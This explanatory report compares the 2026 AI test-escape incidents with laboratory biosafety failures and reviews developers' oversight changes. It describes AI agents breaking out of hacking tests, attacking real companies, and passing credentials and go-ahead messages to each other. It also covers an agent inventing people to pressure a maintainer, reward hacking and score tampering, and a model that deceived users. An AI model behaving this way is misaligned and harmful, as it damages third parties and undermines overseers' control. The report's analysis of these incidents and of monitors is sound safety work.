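Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and its public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review. For a separate assessment, METR saw extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of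 the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement because they can't examine much of the evidence behind it.

### Is testing for dangerous abilities like gain-of-function research?

When an AI developer gives a copy of its model extra training to see how much it could help someone build a weapon, the test resembles the H5N1 bird flu experiments of 2011. The developer may create a more dangerous model in order to learn how worried to be. A thief could steal the altered copy, or the copy could act outside its test environment. Publishing the result could also draw criminals' attention to a use they hadn't thought of, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. Someone who accepts the critics' case against gain-of-function research could therefore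 object to these tests even if the developer's security were excellent.

The main argument against the comparison is that most tests only measure. A finished model learns nothing from being asked hundreds of questions about viruses. An enhanced virus may never exist if nobody makes it, whereas a model may have a dangerous ability whether or not anyone tests for it. The developer also plans to release the model to the public, which a virologist does not plan to do with a virus. Without testing, the danger would remain and the company would be unprepared for it.

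Test results can also directly inform decisions about safeguards, as they did with ASL-3, whereas the benefits of enhancing a virus are usually harder to trace. But the ambiguous results of Anthropic's biology tests show that this advantage of AI testing can be smaller than it sounds.

The two sides could agree about the easy cases. Asking a model questions measures its skills, while rewarding a copy of it thousands of times for breaking into computers probably gives it new ones. When a little extra training brings out an ability, it is harder to say whether the training created the ability or revealed it. Either way, the test is informative, because anyone who stole the weights could do the same training. But the developer should protect the altered copy according to what it can now do.

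Training a new model resembles gain-of-function research more closely than most testing does. Developers set out to make the model more capable and can't fully predict which abilities it will gain. In its summit remarks, Anthropic compared this to a world in which each new car might unexpectedly acquire a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

AI developers would find it difficult to copy the biologists' rules. The US government can ban funding for a few kinds of pathogen enhancement because most biology doesn't involve them. But AI developers are trying to improve general abilities that can be used for good or harm, so a ban on making models more capable would cover most of their work. A narrower ban, for example on models that can help make weapons, would be easier to justify but hard to follow, because the same training that teaches a model ordinary biology may also teach it the dangerous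 parts.

Governments could still borrow the timing of gain-of-function review, which takes place before anyone makes the new virus. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and would let regulators block training if they found the risks unacceptable. Reviewers would have to judge the model before it existed, mostly from how earlier models had behaved.

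## How do the AI escapes of 2026 compare with laboratory escapes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had also acted against real people or organisations. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that security researchers have begun to call this kind of failure an "AI lab leak". The name fits OpenAI's case best because its agents got through a barrier, while in the other cases the internet connection was already open, by mistake or on purpose.

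All the tests measured how well a model could break into computers. During such tests, developers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from misusing a model, because they want to find out the most it can do.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so the company let them use an internal server that fetched packages from outside. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and thought it was secure, but the server had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's manufacturer knew about, and agents used these flaws to reach the internet.

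The trouble began two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August. In May, agents that should have been working separately started leaving notes for each other on the package server. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both at about that time, but the people who later led the security response did not know what they meant.

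On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but according to OpenAI, they saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, security staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and closed the routes they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route.

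Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. These models write out their reasoning before they act. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few withdrew. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read published material about the test and inferred that the answer alone would not earn a pass. In OpenAI's version the answer alone was enough, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

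Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models, and it disclosed this a day later (OpenAI (2026)). By 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal prototype mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

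METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, published a 91-page independent analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warnings of May and June, for which we have mostly OpenAI's own account.

### One testing contractor, several developers

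OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several large developers. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up and the connection was live.

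In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, and attacked a real one with the same name. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this did not make it stop.

In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that everything was simulated. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

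Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models behaved best, but rightly warned against reading much into three cases that nobody had designed as an experiment. It began its review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest break-in happened in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed anything.

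On 5 August, Meta also confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company after Irregular accidentally left internet access on. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a press report that the model had changed that company's internal system. Irregular told Meta about the breach and said it was caused by the same fault Anthropic had described.

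Google confirmed on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It said Gemini had guessed login details or found them online, and had stopped in each case. Google had made sure the three companies knew, but decided it did not need to tell the public because the model had done no damage (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026)). That report says Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July, but according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google said it had detected them itself in July.

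Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the customer cases it discusses mainly to one scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to steal a company's data. Irregular's engineers usually check that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed a little-known website. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The Record noted that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Some news reports blame Irregular for the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI describes that as an internal test.

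### The UK's own testers

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI put no barrier between its agents and the internet, because it wanted to see what a model could do with a human attacker's resources, and it also switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

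In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI published its account a week later and said that no agent had tried to break out of the test environment.

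| Organisation | What should have kept the agents away from real targets | Who noticed first | From first break-in or action to public disclosure | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated computers with one controlled route out | Hugging Face | About ten days | The test, the model and some training |
| Anthropic | A simulation that both companies thought was offline | Anthropic, in a review | More than three months | All hacking tests |
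| Meta | The same contractor's environments | Irregular | Not published | Nothing announced |
| Google | The same contractor's environments | Irregular or Google (accounts differ) | About four months | Nothing announced |
| AISI | The agents' own training and instructions | Its security team | About ten days | Related tests and access to the strongest models |

### What the two kinds of escape have in common

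Anthropic and Irregular relied on a barrier without checking it, a mistake laboratories have often made. In Beijing in 2004, researchers apparently worked with SARS virus that they wrongly thought was dead. Anthropic told its model that there was no internet, which was wrong in the way a label on a vial can be wrong. CDC's mislabelled bird flu hurt nobody, because staff were working behind strong barriers anyway. Claude's test had no second barrier, and the model attacked real companies because it was mistaken about where it was.

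OpenAI's failure is more like the one at Dugway, the Army site that shipped live anthrax. Both organisations had tested their safeguards, and in both cases people overestimated what passing the test proved. OpenAI also had a warning that Dugway apparently lacked. It knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the package server, and it restarted the tests two days later after repairing the faults it had found.

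The AISI case resembles the one at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, where nobody reconsidered the original approval as the work expanded. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Both original decisions may have been reasonable for the work done at the time.

A shared supplier can also spread one mistake to many customers, as Dugway did with anthrax. Irregular's scenario went to several developers, and in both cases a customer discovered the fault. The misunderstanding over internet access resembles the broken drain at Pirbright, for which neither of the site's two occupants was clearly responsible. Irregular now plans to agree on the set-up of each test with its customers and document it, which should make such misunderstandings less likely. Both Anthropic and Irregular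 concede that better monitoring could have caught the incidents earlier.

The delays in reporting were similar. CDC's leaders learned of the H5N1 contamination almost seven weeks after their flu team did, because the team leader saw no release and so thought there was nothing to report. About seven weeks also passed between the end of July, when Google reportedly learned of its incidents, and the public confirmation. Google similarly reasoned that it didn't need to make an announcement because there had been no damage. But it did tell the companies concerned, and its own senior staff evidently knew. At OpenAI, as at CDC, important information wasn't passed up. One team had seen the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders of the July response hadn't understood their importance.

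CDC could probably have used harmless strains in its 2014 anthrax experiment, but AI developers have a better reason to test models with so few safeguards. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Developers would therefore have learned little about what a thief could do with an unprotected model if they had tested it with all those protections in place.

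But this argument only justifies removing safeguards that change the result. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Even so, monitoring the agents would not have made them less capable, so it would not have changed the test's result.

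### What an agent does that a pathogen doesn't

The smallpox virus in Birmingham did not search for the service duct, but OpenAI's agents tried one route after another and found a second within days of staff closing the first. A safety cabinet will keep working if it is maintained, but a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought engineers should isolate risky tests physically, if necessary by plugging in the cables at the data centre, and should be able to cut the connection by hand (Gold, in *What went wrong*). Physical isolation would remove the route the agents used, but it would make it harder to install software during a test or to copy the conditions of a real attack.

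The agents' persistence also depended on the task. OpenAI's test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in. Some of AISI's runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly set-up runs too. Unlike a virus, an agent is trying to complete a task, so developers can reduce the danger by removing impossible problems and rewarding models for giving up, which OpenAI says it has begun to do.

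AI models can also be copied, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. These incidents came closest to contagion when agents used what other agents had passed on or left behind. OpenAI's agents passed tools and stolen credentials to each other between runs that should have been separate. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. One agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, and went ahead after another posted "GO".

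None of the accounts describes a model copying itself onto someone else's computers. The agents reached other systems from machines that the developers or their contractor controlled, so the people in charge could stop them by shutting those machines down, as AISI did within an hour. Nobody can stop a virus this way once it has infected someone outside the laboratory. IBTimes UK suggests that AI leaks could be harder to contain than COVID-19 because an agent needs only an open connection, whereas a pathogen needs a host and time. Agents do move faster, and one went from a single program to administrator control of several Hugging Face systems in 13 hours. But the comparison would be apt only if a model copied its own weights out of its developer's systems and found somewhere to run them.

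The harm also differed. The agents took credentials, code and data, and several companies had to repair their systems, but none of these accounts mentions an injury. The 1978 smallpox escape killed Janet Parker, and the Beijing SARS outbreak killed the mother of an infected student. A hacking agent could hurt people by disrupting a hospital, for example, so the lack of reported injuries in 2026 may be partly due to which systems the agents happened to reach.

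Investigators of AI incidents also have far better records than investigators of laboratory escapes. Nobody knows how smallpox reached Parker, and CDC could not explain its bird flu contamination because the scientist kept no notes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and AISI could read the reasoning its agents wrote as they worked. Investigators have to read this reasoning with care, since AISI still cannot say exactly when its agents recognised that the people they were targeting were real.

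These records also include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which biologists lack for their own work. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in twelve. These rates don't show that one organisation was more careful, because the tests were very different. AISI's rate comes from a single difficult exercise, with the internet left on in every run. But each organisation could repeat its count after changing its safeguards, which would be a much better measure of improvement than university laboratories have.

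However, complete records did not lead to quick discovery. Anthropic's evidence went unread from April until July. The developers also hold the records and decide how much outsiders see. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly edited transcript at first, to protect the organisations affected, and said it was discussing a fuller review with METR.

### Rasmussen's satire

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (October 2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retells the year's AI news as a series of virus leaks. Lab 1's virus infects a competing laboratory, Lab 2 admits to its own leaks while boasting about how dangerous its viruses are, and Labs 3 and 4 hurry to join in. An imaginary member of the public grows increasingly alarmed and asks why nobody outside the labs is in charge. In reality, she writes, virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes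 international rules, and "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Her subtitle is aimed at people who think virologists can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

The satire exaggerates. It has Lab 1 infecting "the government of Australia" and two labs confessing to "thousands" of leaks, so it is not a reliable account of those cases. It also portrays the labs as doing nothing to improve safety, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work and changed their test environments. A real virus that had infected people at several companies would deserve more alarm than these intrusions did, because it could kill them and spread further.

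Her description of virology is too generous. Many American biosafety rules bind only institutions that take federal money. Critics of gain-of-function research argue that some virologists do take catastrophic risks, and the ban on federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments was only three months old when she wrote. The escape in Birmingham happened despite official approval.

She is right about the difference in outside control, though. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, CNN reported that biologists study dangerous viruses under strict regulations and that no such rules stop AI agents from escaping. The difference is clearest after something goes wrong. American laboratories must report every release of a select agent immediately, even if nobody falls ill, and the government publishes the yearly total. A laboratory that learned in July that its anthrax had reached three other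 companies in May would have had to report it. For the AI incidents, the public knows only what each organisation chose to disclose or what journalists found out.

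## Do AI developers share the weaknesses of research laboratories?

In many research laboratories, the scientist who wants an experiment done can start it without review. The safety office can advise but not stop it, and outsiders hear about accidents late. AI developers showed versions of all these weaknesses in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed how they approve, monitor and stop risky work. Most of the public evidence concerns these two companies, and there is much less about Google and Meta.

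| Question | Research laboratories | AI developers | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start risky work without review? | Usually the PI, unless the experiment is of a kind that needs a committee's approval | Company managers, though OpenAI now requires a safety review at each stage | How many runs reviewers have refused |
| When do people assess the hazard? | Before the work if somebody writes a plan, otherwise after an accident | Mostly during and after training, with some new checks beforehand | How well the new checks predict behaviour |
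| Can safety staff stop the work? | Rarely | OpenAI's guidelines give its head of safety a veto over major training runs | Whether anyone has used the veto |
| Must they report accidents outside? | Yes for select agents and some other work | Only for some incidents, under new laws | How many incidents stay inside the company |
| What rewards speed? | Publishing first | Releasing first, and the revenue that follows | How often a deadline has overridden a warning |

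### Who can start a risky run?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in April 2025, required safeguards during development only for models that reached the highest level of dangerous ability, called Critical. Below that level, it mainly restricted release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommended safeguards, but the company's leadership could reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. A university's biosafety committee has more formal power, because it can refuse to approve an experiment.

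OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and a second escape during training. It wrote that developers should need "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence about the risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

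According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once the safety case is written, another member of staff looks for holes in it, writes a dissent and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. In 2014, *Safe Science* similarly recommended that universities consider safety in decisions about professors' tenure and pay.

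The dissent is probably the most useful part, since nobody at CDC had to read a plan for the 2014 anthrax experiment, let alone argue against it. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use by staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, fills part of this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before customers get it. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often the group does so.

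Anthropic's weak point was in smaller decisions. Reinforcement learning takes place in training environments, each of which sets a task and scores the result. If the scoring is flawed, a model can learn to cheat for points, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring its staff were making environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

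Anthropic also tested how much these flaws matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same hacking simulations. An engineer who adds a task with flawed scoring to training is therefore making a safety decision, even if it looks like routine work. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

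### Do developers assess hazards before the work?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in steps and fixing problems as they appear.

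David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, drew the opposite lesson when he resigned. He wrote in The Atlantic that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to plan as nuclear power plants and busy airports do, and to hire safety experts from those industries.

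OpenAI is partly right, because a small trial is often the only way to discover an unknown hazard, as it is for a chemist making a new compound. But a trial is only small if its failures stay inside the company, and in the Hugging Face case they didn't. The operators of Robinson's airports and power stations also mostly understand the work they do, so their methods suit maintaining a test environment better than training a new model.

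Anthropic's checks had a similar weakness. The company reported in September that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the year's incidents did. It has since added tests such as a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which shows whether a model will give up or look for a target elsewhere.

Both companies had also concentrated on other work. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its own staff's use of new models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest activities. Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its internal security, and later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from these evaluations, after the runs had finished. CDC's biosafety committee had a similar gap in its oversight in 2014.

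Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to first confirm that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a setup error leaves the model with access. These checks amount to a hazard analysis for the test, carried out partly by the model.

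### Who can stop the work?

OpenAI's head of safety now has, on paper, a power that the safety office at Texas Tech lacked. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. Now, if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, OpenAI's system automatically pauses the affected training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) put the limit at 30 minutes and reported that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

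OpenAI reported in November that a separate system can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. Off switches can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited an incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop an agent.

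After an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some higher-risk training. A program now blocks suspicious actions during the hacking tests, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's August account does not identify anyone who can veto a whole training run.

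All three of OpenAI's vetoes belong to senior managers. The blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power to stop a run. That would help most when the managers share an assumption that the engineers know is wrong, much as Harran's group at UCLA shared a view of plastic syringes. But if there were too many vetoes, people might use them for ordinary disagreements and then start to ignore them.

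People also need to feel safe objecting. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They published an open letter to the board asking the company to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and denied that their concerns played any part, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from objecting, since many people at CDC feared the consequences of reporting an incident even without a well-known case of punishment.

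### Who outside the company finds out?

American laboratories must report every release of a select agent. AI developers have fewer reporting duties, and even a letter from a member of Congress can't compel them to answer questions about incidents. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained in September that Anthropic had not released the logs of its three break-ins. He said the company also hadn't told him how often its models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, whether it had disclosed those events, or when staff must report an incident to leaders or the government.

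OpenAI's September guidelines call for the company to notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. thezvi objected that the guidelines do not count attempts that a barrier blocked. A laboratory would call these near misses. Such attempts seem to be common at AI developers. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These numbers mix tests with real use, so they are not a rate of escapes.

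The new laws mostly require developers to give information to the public or the state. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted in 2025 that safety evaluations in the United States and Britain were still voluntary. The Decoder has since described the California, New York and Illinois measures as transparency bills. The California and New York measures apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose fines.

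The laws may also not cover internal use of models, where the 2026 accidents happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The Hugging Face break-in came from a test of an unreleased prototype, so it is unclear whether the framework would have applied. The select agent rules, by contrast, apply as soon as a laboratory holds the pathogen.

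Evaluators inside the company could see much more. In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi calls the four organisations credible choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which six technology companies promised to police themselves.

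Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training data, test results and monitoring records to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

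Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a serious restriction, because staff often know things that were never recorded. The outside experts at CDC relied heavily on surveys and interviews, and investigators could not have learned from UCLA's records what Sangji had been taught. Even so, Apollo's access to the training data goes further than the inspections at Dugway, where inspectors never examined how staff killed the anthrax.

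None of these terms lets an evaluator stop a run. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, as the aviation regulator certifies aircraft. OpenAI's position is less clear. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements on the company's behalf. Later that month, OpenAI proposed international standards that it said were not meant to be a licensing system or a compulsory check before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible if national governments decide how to enforce the standards, as OpenAI proposed. There was still no agreed standard for what an independent evaluation should include.

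### What racing does to safety

Like scientists, AI developers race to be first, but they also race for money, which can affect when they test, whether they stop and what they admit. The most direct evidence is in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), which reports that two employees emailed OpenAI executives months before the break-in to say that nobody was properly monitoring tests of the newest models. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages.

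Competition also affects written policy. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. Universities have no comparable clause allowing a laboratory to relax its precautions because a rival group has done so, though some PIs may do so anyway.

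Competition doesn't always keep AI developers from pausing. In 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model and Anthropic postponed a major training run. But both had recently launched strong models, so waiting hurt them less than it would have hurt a company that had fallen behind. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before it cancelled GPT-6.1.

OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't tell whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training these models, opposes a coordinated slowdown and points out that companies already face civil and criminal liability. He also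 said that if the experiments were unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". The Harran case suggests that liability can get an institution's attention, but the case began after someone had died and lasted almost ten years.

### One chain of command, and one set of mistakes

A developer can change its habits much faster than a university. Eastern University needed seven years, dozens of safety staff and much negotiation to satisfy the EPA. Anthropic froze its training environments with a single decision. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and did not let teams return to their old jobs until they had met set criteria. It could do this because everyone worked for the same company. This difference between companies and universities may also explain why industrial chemists report wearing lab coats more often than academic chemists.

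AI developers also have better records than laboratories. OpenAI recommends storing a log of everything its agents do in a form that nobody can alter. A university could not record every movement at every bench, and its researchers would probably object if it tried.

But central control also means that one mistake can affect the whole company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that programs meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but took eleven months to fix it. A careless research group usually endangers itself and its neighbours, while the rest of the university has different habits.

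The chain of command also ends with executives whose company earns more by releasing sooner. A university president may want grants and prestige but rarely depends much on a single experiment. At a developer, the person who can stop all the work in under a minute may also be under the most pressure to continue. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of an AI security company, told the Times that OpenAI's security resembled that of "a research lab that scaled at a blistering pace". His company sells security, so he has a reason to be critical.

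The hazards of AI also change faster than those in laboratories. Tuberculosis spreads in much the same way as it did when engineers designed the first BSL-3 rooms, so laboratories can use the same precautions for decades. AI developers can't keep theirs that long, and Anthropic warns that monitoring gets harder as models improve. OpenAI deals with this by having teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of its systems. OpenAI is right to repeat the test, but using models as testers makes the company depend partly on the honesty and effort of the models it is trying to contain.

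### When people stop taking the rules seriously

Some people who have worked in biology laboratories think that certain biosafety rules mainly protect the institution from blame, such as the instruction to wash for a full fifteen minutes after getting something on your hands. People who know that the material is fairly harmless find this absurd, and they may pay less attention to the rules that matter. A second-hand account of a BSL-3 laboratory working with COVID describes highly trained staff who relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far. They ignored warnings to replace a suit's filter or battery and stayed all night to finish experiments. These are anecdotes, but they fit the way Med Laboratory tidied its shelves for inspectors.

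AI companies write many safety documents, some for regulators and some for their own engineers. If engineers can't tell the two apart, they may treat a safety case as one more form. Having someone argue against the safety case reduces this danger, because that person has to engage with its argument. It would also help to separate the few rules that must never be broken from those that exist for legal reasons. Some people who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome burdensome rules just because they cause delay. Regulators could impose such rules, but staff who think the rules are pointless won't learn good habits from them, and may resist more sensible ones later.

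False alarms could have the same effect. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Suppose a monitor caught all six but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless runs. Staff would get about 1,410 false alarms, and only about one alert in 236 would be real. After a few hundred false alarms, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real one.

Something like this may already have happened at Anthropic, which found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false positives, keeping flawed environments in use for longer. The company is making warnings harder to dismiss. It also expects the people who build the environments to help make the monitors more precise. More precise monitors should do more good, because reviewers are more likely to trust warnings that are usually right.
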